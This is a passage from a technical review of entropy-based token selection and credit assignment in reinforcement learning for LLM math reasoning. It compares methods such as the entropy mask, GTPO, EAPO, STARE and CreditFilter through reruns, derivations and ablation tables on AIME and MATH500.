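Li and colleagues found a tie overall, but the mask's effect differed by benchmark. It raised accuracy on MATH from 71.8 to 74.4 and on Minerva from 25.7 to 27.5, but cut the AIME score by two-thirds. All their AIME scores are very low, probably in part because the grader accepted only an exact string match. If the AIME set had the usual 30 problems, with eight responses to each, correct responses fell from about 14 to about 4.

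Zhao and colleagues found the opposite on AIME, but against a weaker baseline. Their DAPO run scored 24.4 on AIME 2024, whereas Wang and colleagues got 33.3 from DAPO with the same base model and training questions. Even with the mask, the rerun scored only 30.2, below the 33.3 that Wang and colleagues got without it. Part of the gap comes from scoring, since Zhao and colleagues averaged three late checkpoints and Wang and colleagues took the best one.

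The masked run also trained on more tokens than DAPO, 5.2 billion against 2.9 billion, because its responses were longer. When Zhao and colleagues continued the DAPO run to 4.5 billion tokens, it still scored 25.6 and 20.6 on the two AIME sets, so extra training text alone doesn't explain the mask's lead.

Different limits on response length may explain some of the disagreement. In the original experiments, the masked 8B model averaged 9,494 tokens per response on AIME 2024, and the DAPO model averaged 6,885. Li and colleagues capped responses at 8,192 tokens during training, which would have cut off many of the longer solutions that the mask seems to encourage. Zhao and colleagues allowed 20,480, as the original study did. But none of these experiments varied only the cap, and the setups differ in other ways. For example, Li and colleagues switched off dynamic sampling and gave responses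 without a boxed answer a lower reward than wrong answers.

Scores can also vary widely between runs of the same method. Zhao and colleagues trained DAPO three times, changing only the seed that orders the training questions, and it scored 83.0, 85.8 and 66.0 on MATH500. That range of about 20 points is alarming because papers in this area often report only one run per method. The same three runs scored 24.4, 25.6 and 16.3 on AIME 2024, and 17.7, 19.2 and 13.1 on AIME 2025. The masked run beat all three on both AIME sets, which makes its lead there more credible than a comparison with a single DAPO run would, but the masked result still comes from one run.

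### A random fifth of the tokens

The original argument was that the most uncertain fifth of tokens carry the learning signal, because training on them alone is enough. To test this inference, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on a random fifth of the tokens. The final accuracy was 42.60 per cent, which is 97.8 per cent of the 43.55 per cent reached by training on all tokens. Averaged over the last five checkpoints, the random fifth reached 96.4 per cent of the full score.

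This quick diagnostic experiment used 40 per cent of the training data and subsets of the test problems. With the full data, random selection averaged 33.70 ± 0.71, which is 98 per cent of DAPO's 34.39 ± 0.47. These percentages are shares of the final accuracy, not of the improvement from training. For instance, if the base model had scored 30 in the diagnostic setup, the random fifth would have recovered 93 per cent of the gain.

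The reason it works is the same reason an opinion poll works. Let *g*ₜ be the gradient from token *t*, meaning the change in the model's weights that this token calls for. With *T* tokens in the batch, the full update follows their average:

$$\bar g = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t$$

Now keep each token with probability *p*, regardless of what it is. Let *m*ₜ be 1 for a kept token and 0 for a dropped one, and divide by the expected number of kept tokens:

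$$\hat g = \frac{1}{pT}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t\, g_t$$

Since *m*ₜ equals 1 with probability *p*, its average is *p*, and the average of ĝ over all possible random masks is exactly ḡ. The mask adds noise but no bias. The expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat g-\bar g\rVert^2 = \frac{1-p}{pT}\cdot\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert g_t\rVert^2$$

(Li and colleagues divide by the actual number of kept tokens, which makes almost no difference in a large batch.)

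When a fifth of the tokens are kept, (1 − *p*)/*p* is 4, so the squared error is four times the average squared token gradient, divided by the number of tokens. Individual token gradients largely cancel, so they can be far longer than their average. Suppose their average squared length is 10,000 times that of the full gradient. A mini-batch of 32 questions, with eight responses each and 2,000 tokens per response, has 512,000 tokens. The squared error is then 40,000/512,000, or about 8 per cent of the squared length of the full gradient. The masked and full updates point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.96. With a single response of 2,000 tokens, the similarity would be only about 0.22. Random masking therefore changes the update much less in large batches than in small ones. In the experiment, the reward during training lagged behind that of the full-token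 run, as expected from a noisier update.

The derivation applies only when tokens are selected without regard to what they are. A mask that selects uncertain tokens estimates the average gradient over those tokens rather than over all tokens, however large the batch.

An arbitrary fifth of the tokens also suffices, so the success of the most uncertain fifth doesn't by itself show that those tokens are special. The control doesn't show that forks are unimportant either, because a random fifth of the tokens includes about a fifth of the forks. Even if forks supplied the entire useful gradient, a random mask would still pass on an unbiased but noisier version of it.

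The claim depends on the uncertain fifth of tokens beating a random fifth. In the full-data runs by Li and colleagues, the uncertain fifth led by 0.65 points on average, which is within the spread between runs. It was ahead by 3.5 points on MATH and 4.5 on Minerva, but random selection was ahead by 6.3 on AIME, where its score of 8.12 per cent also beat DAPO's.

A good subset may not need to consist mainly of forks. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) selects "unique" tokens by how their distributions deviate, rather than by entropy alone. Updating only the top tenth gave a higher stable reward than updating every token. In a trained 1.5-billion-parameter model, about half of the selected tokens were high-entropy and half were low-entropy. The comparison uses reward during training, which is weaker evidence than accuracy on a separate test.

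### Confident tokens on their own

The result depends on which fifth of the tokens is used for training. When Li and colleagues trained on the least uncertain fifth of each response, most measures stayed very low and the responses shrank to almost nothing. The original run on the least uncertain 80 per cent of tokens also did poorly.

*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) gives a theoretical reason. Learning that a response was correct changes the probabilities of the tokens at an earlier position, and the average size of that change has an upper bound that is small where entropy is low. At a position with 0.01 nats, the model nearly always writes the same token, so learning the outcome can hardly change the probabilities on average. Like the limit on the forking value, this bound still permits a rare slip that ruins the answer.

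Adam-type optimisers may worsen the results of training on confident tokens alone. They rescale small gradients, so they could amplify a weak, noisy signal that the forking tokens would normally outweigh.

In an ordinary update, by contrast, these confident tokens have little influence. *What Broke & Why* compares a base model with the same model after 200 training steps, on 2,048 tokens from 32 mathematics problems. The more uncertain half of the tokens accounted for 99.8 per cent of the change, and the top tenth alone for 70.3 per cent. The comparison measures where the change appears, not which tokens caused it, but it may explain why training on all tokens, a random fifth or the most uncertain fifth can give similar results. Each selection includes plenty of uncertain tokens, and the confident ones add little.

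The result of the random control is therefore compatible with the failure of training on confident tokens alone. Training needs some uncertain tokens but not all of them, and removing the confident ones doesn't reliably help models of this size.

### One cut for the batch, or one for each response?

The mask keeps a fifth of the tokens, but that fifth can be taken from different sets. The script that Wang and colleagues released ranks tokens within micro-batches of 32 responses. Zhao and colleagues argue that tokens should be ranked only against others in the same response.

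Suppose a question has two responses. The correct one is confident, has 10 tokens and gets an advantage of +1. The wrong one is rambling, has 20 tokens and gets an advantage of −1. Twenty per cent of the 30 tokens is 6.

| | Correct response | Wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| Highest entropies (nats) | 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 | 2.1, 1.8, 1.5, 1.3, 1.2, 1.0 |
| Tokens kept by DAPO | 10 | 20 |
| Tokens kept by one cut for the batch | 0 | 6 |
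| Tokens kept by a cut in each response | 2 | 4 |

When a single cutoff is applied to the whole batch, all six selected tokens come from the wrong response. The update then directly lowers the probability of those tokens, and nothing reinforces the choices that led to the right answer. Applying a separate cutoff to each response keeps the two main choices in the correct solution and preserves DAPO's ratio of one positive token to two negative ones.

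Real responses show a milder form of the same imbalance. When tokens are ranked from highest to lowest entropy, those between 10 and 15 per cent of the way down averaged 1.05 nats in correct solutions by Qwen3-8B-Base. In wrong solutions, entropy did not fall to that level until between 20 and 30 per cent of the way down. A shared threshold of about 1.05 nats would keep roughly an eighth of the tokens in a typical correct response and a quarter of those in a typical wrong one.

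Zhao and colleagues measured the effect on training by adding the 20 per cent rule to their own DAPO settings with each kind of cut. The table also includes a repeat of the run with the released script.

| Selection | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens (DAPO) | 83.0 | 24.4 | 17.7 |
| Released script, cut across 32 responses | 82.7 | 30.2 | 23.6 |
| DAPO settings, cut across the whole batch | 74.1 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
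| DAPO settings, cut within each response | 82.5 | 32.2 | 26.3 |

With the same settings, applying the token cutoff within each response instead of across the batch raised the three test scores by 8.4, 12.9 and 11.4 points, a large gain for a small code change. Some of that gain may be due to bad luck in the whole-batch run. The released script also ranks tokens across responses, yet it came within 3 points of the within-response version on every test. The whole-batch run's three scores also all lie inside the range that DAPO covered when only the order of the questions changed.

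The released script and the whole-batch version differ in more than the size of the group they rank. The script recomputes entropy with the current policy at every update, warms up the learning rate over ten steps, uses stronger weight decay and accepts mathematically equivalent answers during training. It also averages the loss over the kept tokens instead of all tokens, though Adam largely cancels the effect. The reimplementation in *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) also averages over the kept tokens.

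Zhao and colleagues provide firmer support for ranking tokens within each response. One version they trained kept the top fifth of tokens in each response, gave less weight to correct answers to easy questions, and returned to equal weights when the model's entropy rose too high. Across three seeds, it averaged 34.7 on AIME 2024 and 26.1 on AIME 2025, compared with 22.1 and 16.7 for DAPO, and its worst run beat DAPO's best on both sets. The adjustment for easy questions alone doesn't explain the gain, because a run with that adjustment and no token selection did worse than DAPO.

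The within-response cut isn't sufficient, however. Li and colleagues also selected the top fifth of each response, and they found no average gain.

### Shuffling and reversing the ranking

Zhao and colleagues ran a second kind of control with their own method, CreditFilter. This method reduces a token's weight smoothly with its entropy rank, instead of dropping it to zero after the first fifth. For the control, they kept the same set of weights but changed which tokens received them.

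| Tokens with the largest weights | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain in each response | 87.6 | 33.8 | 27.7 |
| Most uncertain in the batch | 82.6 | 26.4 | 19.4 |
| Random tokens in each response | 84.9 | 25.5 | 21.7 |
| Most confident in each response | 69.4 | 17.6 | 11.9 |
| None, all weights equal (DAPO) | 83.0 | 24.4 | 17.7 |

Random weights did slightly better than DAPO, which fits the finding that most tokens can be left out of training if they are chosen at random. Reversing the order did serious damage, and the model's entropy collapsed to 0.01 nats. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training reinforced the model's most confident tokens until it stopped exploring.

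The comparison between the first and third rows is the best evidence that choosing tokens by entropy helps. Those runs differ only in the order of the tokens, and the entropy order is ahead by 2.7, 8.3 and 6.0 points. CreditFilter's scores had a standard deviation of about 4 points on each AIME set across three seeds, so the two AIME gaps are probably real but their size is uncertain. The result also conflicts with Li and colleagues' finding that a random fifth of tokens did better on AIME than the most uncertain fifth. The longer response limit may again have favoured the forking tokens here.

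Ranking across the batch removed most of the advantage even with these smoother weights, and on MATH500 it was slightly worse than shuffling. Selecting uncertain tokens can therefore do no better than chance if most of them come from rambling, failed solutions.

### The case against unlikely tokens

A month before the entropy mask appeared, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) published nearly the opposite advice in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*. They argue that unlikely tokens have too much influence on training and that likely ones need more.

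They start from the factor 1 − *p* in the update for a token of probability *p*. They prove that, under mild assumptions about the network, the gradient at every layer lies between two constant multiples of this factor. A token with probability 0.1 therefore tends to produce a gradient about nine times as large as one with probability 0.9.

They then examined GRPO updates to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. When they updated only the tokens with probabilities below 0.25, the probabilities of likely tokens changed more than when they updated the likely tokens themselves. In a normal update, the probabilities of slightly fewer than half of the likely tokens in successful responses moved in the intended direction, because the updates for unlikely tokens also shifted them through the shared weights.

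Yang and colleagues propose two remedies. Advantage Reweighting scales a token's advantage by its probability:

$$A' = \big[\alpha\,p + (1-\alpha)\big]\,A$$

With α at 0.5, a token with probability 0.9 keeps 95 per cent of its advantage and one with probability 0.1 keeps 55 per cent. The other remedy, Lopti, updates the unlikely tokens first and then the likely ones. If the first stage wrongly lowers the probability of a likely token, that token's gradient grows, and the second stage can correct the error. On the puzzles, with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the first remedy improved on GRPO by 35.9 per cent, Lopti by 38.5 per cent and the two together by 46.2 per cent.

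Advantage Reweighting conflicts with the entropy mask because uncertain positions tend to produce unlikely tokens. *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) found this inverse relationship between entropy and token probability in Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, although it treats the two sets of findings as complementary. The overlap is only partial, since a rare mistake at a confident position, for example, has both low probability and low entropy. The mask drops that token and Advantage Reweighting with α at 0.5 halves its weight, so the methods roughly agree. They disagree about ordinary tokens at confident positions, which the mask drops and reweighting preserves, and about unlikely tokens at high-entropy forks, which the mask keeps at full weight and reweighting reduces.

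### How repeated updates change the answer

*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) traces the disagreement to the number of gradient steps each group took on a batch of responses. Yang and colleagues took 2, and Wang and colleagues took 16. With more steps, the policy drifts further from the one that generated the responses, and clipping removes more tokens from the update, most of them unlikely ones.

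To see why, suppose the earlier steps have changed a token's raw score by a small amount Δ. Its log-probability changes by about (1 − *p*)Δ, so the importance ratio *r* moves from 1 to about 1 + (1 − *p*)Δ. Across many tokens with the same probability, the variance of the ratio is approximately

$$\operatorname{Var}(r \mid p) \approx \kappa^2(1-p)^2$$

where κ measures how far the updates have shifted the scores. In the paper's measurements, the variance grew with 1 − *p* to the power 1.90 ± 0.14, close to the predicted 2.

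If κ is 0.1 after a couple of steps, the ratio for a token with probability 0.1 has a standard deviation of 0.09. DAPO's upper limit of 1.28 is then about three standard deviations away, so few such tokens reach it. If further steps raise κ to 0.5, the standard deviation becomes 0.45 and the limit is only 0.6 standard deviations away, although the approximation is rough for shifts this large. Even with κ at 0.5, the ratio for a token with probability 0.9 has a standard deviation of just 0.05 and stays well inside the limit.

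Unlikely tokens therefore start with the largest gradients but are the first to lose them. The paper calls this gradient dominance reversal and reports it in Qwen2.5-7B during GRPO training on mathematics. Unlikely tokens produced much larger gradients than likely ones while the policy was close to the one that generated the responses. As the policy drifted away, clipping removed the unlikely tokens' contribution and likely tokens came to dominate the gradient.

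On this account, each recommendation suits the setup it came from. With 2 steps per batch, the noisy gradients of unlikely tokens reach the model almost intact, so reducing them stabilises training. With 16 steps, clipping has already removed many of the most volatile of these tokens, so it is safer to concentrate on the uncertain tokens that remain. The paper's method, ACPO, sets separate clipping limits for tokens of different probability, based on how much their ratios vary. It outperformed DAPO on mathematics, questions about tables and logic puzzles, with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters.

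The mechanism is well supported, but it may not be the whole explanation. The two original studies also used different tasks and models, and the theory deals more with a token's probability than with the entropy of its position. The reruns of the mask don't follow the expected pattern either. Li and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both took 16 steps per batch, where the mask should have worked best, and found no average gain. Zhao and colleagues took only 4, and theirs was the rerun in which the mask helped on AIME.

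## How can a token's share of the reward depend on its entropy?

The entropy mask gives a token either its whole advantage or none of it. Advantage shaping keeps every token in the update and bases the size of its reward or penalty on its entropy. Some methods add an entropy term to the advantage, while others divide a fixed amount of credit among the tokens. Nearly all give more credit to uncertain tokens in correct responses, but they differ in how they treat uncertain tokens in wrong ones.

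### Adding entropy to the advantage

The simplest method comes from *Reasoning with Exploration*, which inserts one line of code between computing the advantages and computing the loss. For a token with advantage *A* at a position with entropy *H*, that line computes

$$A' = A + \min\left(\alpha H,\ \frac{|A|}{\kappa}\right)$$

Here α sets the strength of the entropy term and κ, which must exceed 1, caps it. The code stops gradients from flowing through *H*, so *H* acts as a constant during optimisation. For GRPO, the researchers set α to 0.4 and κ to 2.

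| Entropy (nats) | Amount added | Advantage of +1 becomes | Advantage of −1 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.004 | +1.004 | −0.996 |
| 0.7 | 0.28 | +1.28 | −0.72 |
| 2.0 | 0.5 (capped from 0.8) | +1.5 | −0.5 |

Routine tokens keep almost exactly the advantage that GRPO gave them. A token chosen at a fork gets a larger reward if the response was correct and a smaller penalty if it was wrong. The cap, which takes effect at 1.25 nats in this example, prevents a penalty from turning into a reward.

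Shaping and an entropy bonus both use entropy, but a bonus pushes the whole distribution towards evenness, whereas shaping acts only through the sampled token. If the model wrote "Let" at a 60/40 fork and got the right answer, shaping makes the push towards "Let" 28 per cent stronger, even though "Let" was already the more likely word. Repeated pushes of this kind concentrate the distribution on one choice. As entropy falls, the added term shrinks, so the model gets less extra credit as it becomes more confident.

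In GRPO training of Qwen2.5-7B, average entropy at step 2,000 was 0.17 nats with shaping and 0.34 without it. Both runs used clip-higher, and removing it from the baseline lowered entropy to 0.03. With an ordinary entropy bonus instead, entropy spiked after step 1,500. The shaped model used connectives and checked its own work more often than the baseline, and with higher confidence. The method therefore seems to make these exploratory steps routine rather than keep the model's choices uncertain.

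The paper's explanation considers only successful responses, and including failures complicates it. In policy-gradient training, adding an amount to a token's reward leaves the average update unchanged if that amount depends only on the text so far. Suppose the method adds 0.28 at the 60/40 fork whatever the outcome. In 60 per cent of samples the model draws "Let", and the addition raises that word's score by 0.28 × 0.4. In the other 40 per cent it draws the alternative, and the addition lowers the score of "Let" by 0.28 × 0.6, so the two effects cancel on average.

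Below the cap, the added term is of this kind, so it can affect training only through chance variation in the samples or through later gradient steps on the same batch, where clipping keeps it from cancelling out. Above the cap, the added term depends on whether the response is correct. In a group with three correct responses out of eight, it is 0.65 for a correct response and 0.39 for a wrong one, which strengthens the average update at forks. With five correct out of eight, the two amounts swap, which weakens the update.

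Shaping improves single-sample accuracy modestly but consistently. The table shows accuracy without and with it. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is an older algorithm that trains a second network to help estimate advantages.

| Base model and algorithm | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 11.9 → 12.6 | 10.7 → 11.8 | 55.6 → 57.8 | 55.3 → 58.5 |
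| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 14.2 → 16.8 | 7.9 → 11.7 | 51.8 → 56.1 | 57.9 → 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO | 30.9 → 33.7 | 16.3 → 17.6 | 66.9 → 69.8 | 83.0 → 83.1 |

All twelve scores rose, by 2.3 points on average, but the table doesn't show how much results varied across training runs. The ordinary entropy bonus, tested with GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B, did worse than shaping on three of the tests and better on AIME 2024, where it scored 16.0. The researchers also tried Llama models, which stopped writing out their reasoning within a few training iterations under plain GRPO or PPO.

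### Dividing up a fixed amount of credit

Because the added term is never negative, it raises the total advantage of every response, right or wrong. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, instead keep each response's average advantage fixed and move credit between its tokens. Their method, EAPO, first gives each token an uncertainty score *h* between 0 and 1. Tokens at or below the 10th percentile of entropy in the batch score 0, those at or above the 90th score 1, and the rest fall in between. The token's advantage is then multiplied by

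$$w_t = \frac{e^{\kappa s h_t}}{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{u=1}^{T} e^{\kappa s h_u}}$$

where *T* is the number of tokens, κ is the strength of the effect, and *s* is +1 for a response with a positive advantage and −1 for one with a negative advantage.

*Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule with a different measure of uncertainty and gives a worked example. Three tokens have uncertainty scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, and κ is the logarithm of 4. In a successful response, the exponentials are 1, 2 and 4. Dividing by their mean, 7/3, gives weights of 0.43, 0.86 and 1.71, so the most uncertain token gets four times as much reward as the most confident one. In a failed response, the exponentials are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and the weights become 1.71, 0.86 and 0.43, so the most confident token gets most of the penalty.

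Yeo and colleagues prove that the exponential weights maximise the average uncertainty of the credited tokens, minus a penalty for moving away from equal shares. In a failed response, the weights instead minimise the average uncertainty plus that penalty. A larger κ weakens the penalty, and as κ approaches zero the method becomes GRPO.

An earlier method, GTPO, also reverses its entropy weighting between correct and wrong responses. *GTPO and GRPO-S* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares tokens at the same position in different responses to a question. Suppose three correct responses have entropies of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 nats at their 50th token. GTPO gives each token a base reward of 1 and divides a bonus pool of 0.3 in proportion to entropy, so the rewards become 1.025, 1.075 and 1.2. They total 3.3 however the entropies are distributed, so the model can't increase the total by being more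 uncertain. For wrong responses, GTPO weights tokens by the inverse of entropy, and the same three entropies give penalties of 1.21, 1.07 and 1.03. It then normalises the rewards and the penalties separately.

Comparing tokens by position is a weakness because the 50th token of one solution may open a new argument while the 50th token of another sits in the middle of a formula. The full bonus pool is also distributed at a position even when every token there is nearly certain. If the entropies are 0.001 and 0.009 nats, for example, the second token gets 90 per cent of the bonus. Tan and colleagues list ranking within each response as an alternative for future work.

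The experiments compared GTPO with DAPO and with the entropy mask, using Qwen2.5 models trained with responses of up to 4,096 tokens. Scores are averages over 32 samples.

| Method | 7B, AIME 2024 | 7B, AIME 2025 | 32B, AIME 2024 | 32B, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 21.2 | 13.3 | 34.1 | 21.7 |
| DAPO with the entropy mask | 30.8 | 15.2 | 34.7 | 23.2 |
| GTPO | 34.2 | 16.7 | 35.2 | 26.9 |

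GTPO scores highest in every comparison, but it beats the mask by 0.5 to 3.7 points, which is about one AIME problem at most. At 7 billion parameters, DAPO did worse than plain GRPO (21.2 against 28.4 on AIME 2024), so GTPO's large gain over DAPO there partly reflects a weak baseline.

### Uncertainty as a modifier

HAPO, the method proposed in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, makes a smaller adjustment, and it increases the advantage's magnitude for high-entropy tokens and reduces it for low-entropy ones whether the advantage is positive or negative. It calculates how many standard deviations a token's entropy lies above or below its group's average, limits that number to half the size of the advantage in either direction, and adds a fifth of the result to the advantage's magnitude. The advantage therefore changes by at most 10 per cent. An advantage of +1 can rise to +1.1 for a high-entropy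 token or fall to +0.9 for a low-entropy one, and an advantage of −1 can become −1.1 or −0.9 respectively.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HAPO averaged 48.6 on six mathematics tests, nearly 5 points more than GRPO at 43.8. DAPO averaged 47.2, and the entropy mask and the additive method both averaged 47.9. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, HAPO averaged 57.0, just ahead of KL-Cov at 56.5 and the additive method at 56.3.

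*ERPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2027) uses entropy only to scale a second signal, the change in the sampled token's log-probability since the start of training, measured against a frozen reference model. Because early and late tokens behave differently, ERPO compares this change with the changes for tokens at a similar relative position in other responses to the same question. A token whose log-probability has risen more than theirs gets extra credit in a correct response and an extra penalty in a wrong one. An entropy-based gate makes these corrections large at uncertain positions and small at confident ones.

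Yu and colleagues motivated the gate with a test on 50 MATH problems that Qwen2.5-3B had solved. They replaced one token with a random one from the vocabulary and let the model continue. Replacing a token from the most uncertain 5 per cent lowered accuracy more than replacing one from the least uncertain 5 per cent, over 2,460 trials of each kind. In training, ERPO had its clearest advantage over GRPO at 3 billion parameters and was only competitive at 1.5 and 7 billion. Its correction also depends on training history as much as on uncertainty, so its results are weak evidence about the effect of entropy alone.

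Yeo and colleagues trained several of these methods in one setup, so the results are more fairly comparable than scores from separate papers. The table shows each method's avg@32 score, averaged over six mathematics tests. The last two columns are for models that had already learned to reason at length.

| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B | Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
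| GRPO | 24.5 | 26.8 | 70.4 | 73.3 |
| Additive entropy term | 25.4 | 27.3 | 71.3 | 73.1 |
| Entropy mask | 24.5 | 29.7 | 70.2 | 73.7 |
| HAPO | 24.0 | 26.8 | 70.8 | 72.3 |
| EAPO | 31.0 | 34.0 | 72.4 | 74.3 |

EAPO beats GRPO by about 7 points on the two base models, but by only 1 or 2 on the others. HAPO's large gain disappears in this comparison. As usual, a group tested its own method against baselines it ran itself, and the table has no error bars.

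### Reweighting towards a target entropy

*STARE* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) ranks tokens by surprisal, the negative logarithm of the sampled token's probability, instead of by the entropy of their positions.

Their derivation follows what one ordinary policy-gradient step does to entropy. If the model sampled a token of probability *p* with advantage *A*, then for a small step size η the entropy at that position changes by

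$$\Delta H \approx -\eta A\,\Phi(p), \qquad \Phi(p) = p(\ln p + H) - \sum_x \pi(x)^2\big(\ln \pi(x) + H\big)$$

At a fork with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, Φ is 0.107 for the likelier token and −0.249 for the rarer one. Rewarding the rarer token raises entropy 2.3 times as much as rewarding the likelier one lowers it, but the model samples the rarer token 2.3 times less often. Weighted by probability, each effect is about 0.075, so they cancel on average. Luo and colleagues prove that this balance holds for every distribution. In practice, entropy falls because advantage is correlated with probability, but the correlation is weak, so a slight change in the weights should be enough to reverse the trend. In this example, giving the rarer token 10 per cent more weight changes the average effect from zero to a small rise in entropy.

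In successful responses, STARE multiplies the advantage of the most surprising 10 per cent of tokens by 1.1, but only when the batch's average entropy is below 0.3 nats. Otherwise, all weights return to 1. Without this condition, even a multiplier of 1.01 slowed the entropy collapse on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, multipliers of 1.05 and above made entropy climb steadily, and a multiplier of 2 made it diverge. With the condition, every multiplier tested between 1.05 and 1.5 brought entropy close to the target.

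Over 5,000 training steps, that model reached 44.2 per cent on AIME 2024 and 23.8 on AIME 2025 with STARE, compared with 37.1 and 17.7 with a version of GRPO that used dynamic sampling and a token-level loss. At 32 billion parameters, STARE raised the average over six tests from 56.1 to 60.7. Luo's group took one gradient step per batch, so the importance ratios stayed near 1 and clip-higher could not have helped. Their baseline's entropy fell almost to zero in the first 1,000 steps, and its accuracy stopped improving at about the same time.

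STARE did not help in a setup where entropy collapse was not the problem. Zhao and colleagues added it to DAPO on Qwen3-8B-Base, and it scored 18.9 on AIME 2024, against 24.4 for DAPO alone. Average entropy was below 0.3 only between steps 10 and 39, so STARE was inactive for the rest of the 400 steps. STARE also cannot lower entropy when it is too high.

### CreditFilter

CreditFilter, which Zhao and colleagues developed from their measurements of the forking value (how much the choice at a position changes the chance of success), ranks tokens by entropy within each response. Let *q* be a token's position in that ranking as a fraction of the response's length, so the most uncertain tokens have *q* near 0 and the most confident one has *q* equal to 1. The advantage is multiplied by

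$$w(q) = \max\big(2^{-q/\lambda},\ \varepsilon\big)$$

The width λ is the distance in the ranking over which the weight halves, and the floor ε is the smallest weight allowed. Correct responses use λ = 0.10 and ε = 0.1, while wrong responses use λ = 0.14 and no floor. The widths are based on how quickly the fork probability (the chance that two draws would give different tokens) falls along the ranking in the base model.

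| Place in the response's entropy ranking | Weight, correct response | Weight, wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.10 (floor) | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0.10 (floor) | 0.007 |

The average weight is about 0.2 for both correct and incorrect responses. An Adam-type optimiser largely cancels this overall reduction, but it would not cancel an imbalance between the two groups. Without the floor, the average for correct responses would be only 0.144. The floor raises that average to about 0.2 and also keeps a small reward for the routine tokens that finish a solution and state the answer.

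*Damping* reduces the reward for correct answers to easy questions. If a fraction *p̂* of the responses to a question are correct, CreditFilter multiplies their positive advantages by 1 − *p̂*. With seven correct responses out of eight, damping cuts each correct response's advantage from +0.38 to +0.05, while the incorrect response keeps its advantage of −2.65. On easy questions, the model therefore learns mostly from its occasional mistakes.

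The *fallback* removes the weights when the model becomes too uncertain. The weights apply in full below an average entropy of 1.5 nats, and every token counts equally above 3.0 nats. In between, the method mixes the two, in equal parts at 2.25 nats. Zhao and colleagues suggest that at high entropy many uncertain positions offer only interchangeable wording, so the ranking no longer identifies real forks. They chose the upper limit after finding that pilot runs that stayed above 3 nats finished with lower accuracy. In the main run, the weights were fully on in 64 per cent of steps and fully off in 8 per cent.

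They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with CreditFilter three times, using the same question orders as in the three DAPO runs described earlier.

| Method | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 78.3 ± 10.7 | 22.1 ± 5.0 | 16.7 ± 3.2 |
| CreditFilter | 86.0 ± 2.5 | 32.6 ± 4.2 | 25.8 ± 3.5 |
| Difference | 7.7 | 10.5 | 9.1 |

This is some of the strongest evidence for entropy-based credit, because CreditFilter's worst run beat DAPO's best on both AIME sets. The MATH500 difference is less certain, since one poor DAPO run accounts for much of it. The median difference over the three orderings is 4.6 points on MATH500, 9.4 on AIME 2024 and 10.0 on AIME 2025. CreditFilter's responses were longer, so it trained on 2.1 times as many tokens in the same number of steps. It still led when Zhao and colleagues compared the methods at equal training tokens.

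They also removed or changed parts of the method, with one run each.

| Version | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CreditFilter | 87.6 | 33.8 | 27.7 |
| Widths updated during training | 88.7 | 36.7 | 26.8 |
| Hard cut at the top 20% of each response | 85.4 | 38.0 | 28.0 |
| Widths doubled | 72.2 | 21.8 | 19.0 |
| No floor | 86.2 | 33.8 | 25.4 |
| No fallback | 84.2 | 32.7 | 23.3 |
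| No damping | 79.2 | 30.4 | 22.8 |
| Damping without the entropy weights | 71.3 | 16.8 | 13.8 |
| DAPO | 83.0 | 24.4 | 17.7 |

The floor and the fallback make little difference beyond the noise. The entropy weights and damping seem to work only in combination, at least on MATH500, where either one alone did worse than DAPO. But the exact shape of the weights matters less than the theory behind them suggests. Zhao and colleagues scored each shape from 0 to 1 by how closely it followed the forking values they had measured. CreditFilter scored 0.61 for correct responses and 0.64 for wrong ones. The hard cut scored only 0.40 and 0.51, yet its accuracy over three seeds was close to CreditFilter's. With the widths doubled, the shape scored 0.57 and 0.48, no worse overall than the hard cut, but accuracy fell by 9 to 15 points. Giving most of the credit to the tokens at the top of the ranking seems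 to matter more than matching the forking value throughout.

Concentrating credit in this way can also make each update change the model's output more. Zhao and colleagues trained three checkpoints from the CreditFilter run for five more steps, using either the entropy weights or equal weights. The entropy weights shifted the model's token probabilities 1.4 to 2.3 times as far as equal weights did, measured by KL divergence, although the model's parameters moved no further. When training started from a DAPO checkpoint, the entropy weights shifted the probabilities slightly less than equal weights did.

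### Penalties in failed responses

In correct responses, these methods give uncertain tokens more credit, except for ERPO, which makes larger corrections to them. For wrong responses, the methods take one of two approaches.

| Method | Penalty on uncertain tokens | Penalty on confident tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy mask | Full | None |
| CreditFilter | Nearly full at the top of the ranking | Almost none |
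| HAPO | Up to 10% larger | Up to 10% smaller |
| ERPO | Larger if training has promoted the token, smaller if not | Little change |
| Additive entropy term | Up to 50% smaller | Almost unchanged |
| GTPO | Smaller | Larger |
| EAPO | Smaller | Larger |

(A figure caption in the GTPO paper describes the opposite treatment of wrong responses, but the equations and the text both put the larger penalty on confident tokens.)

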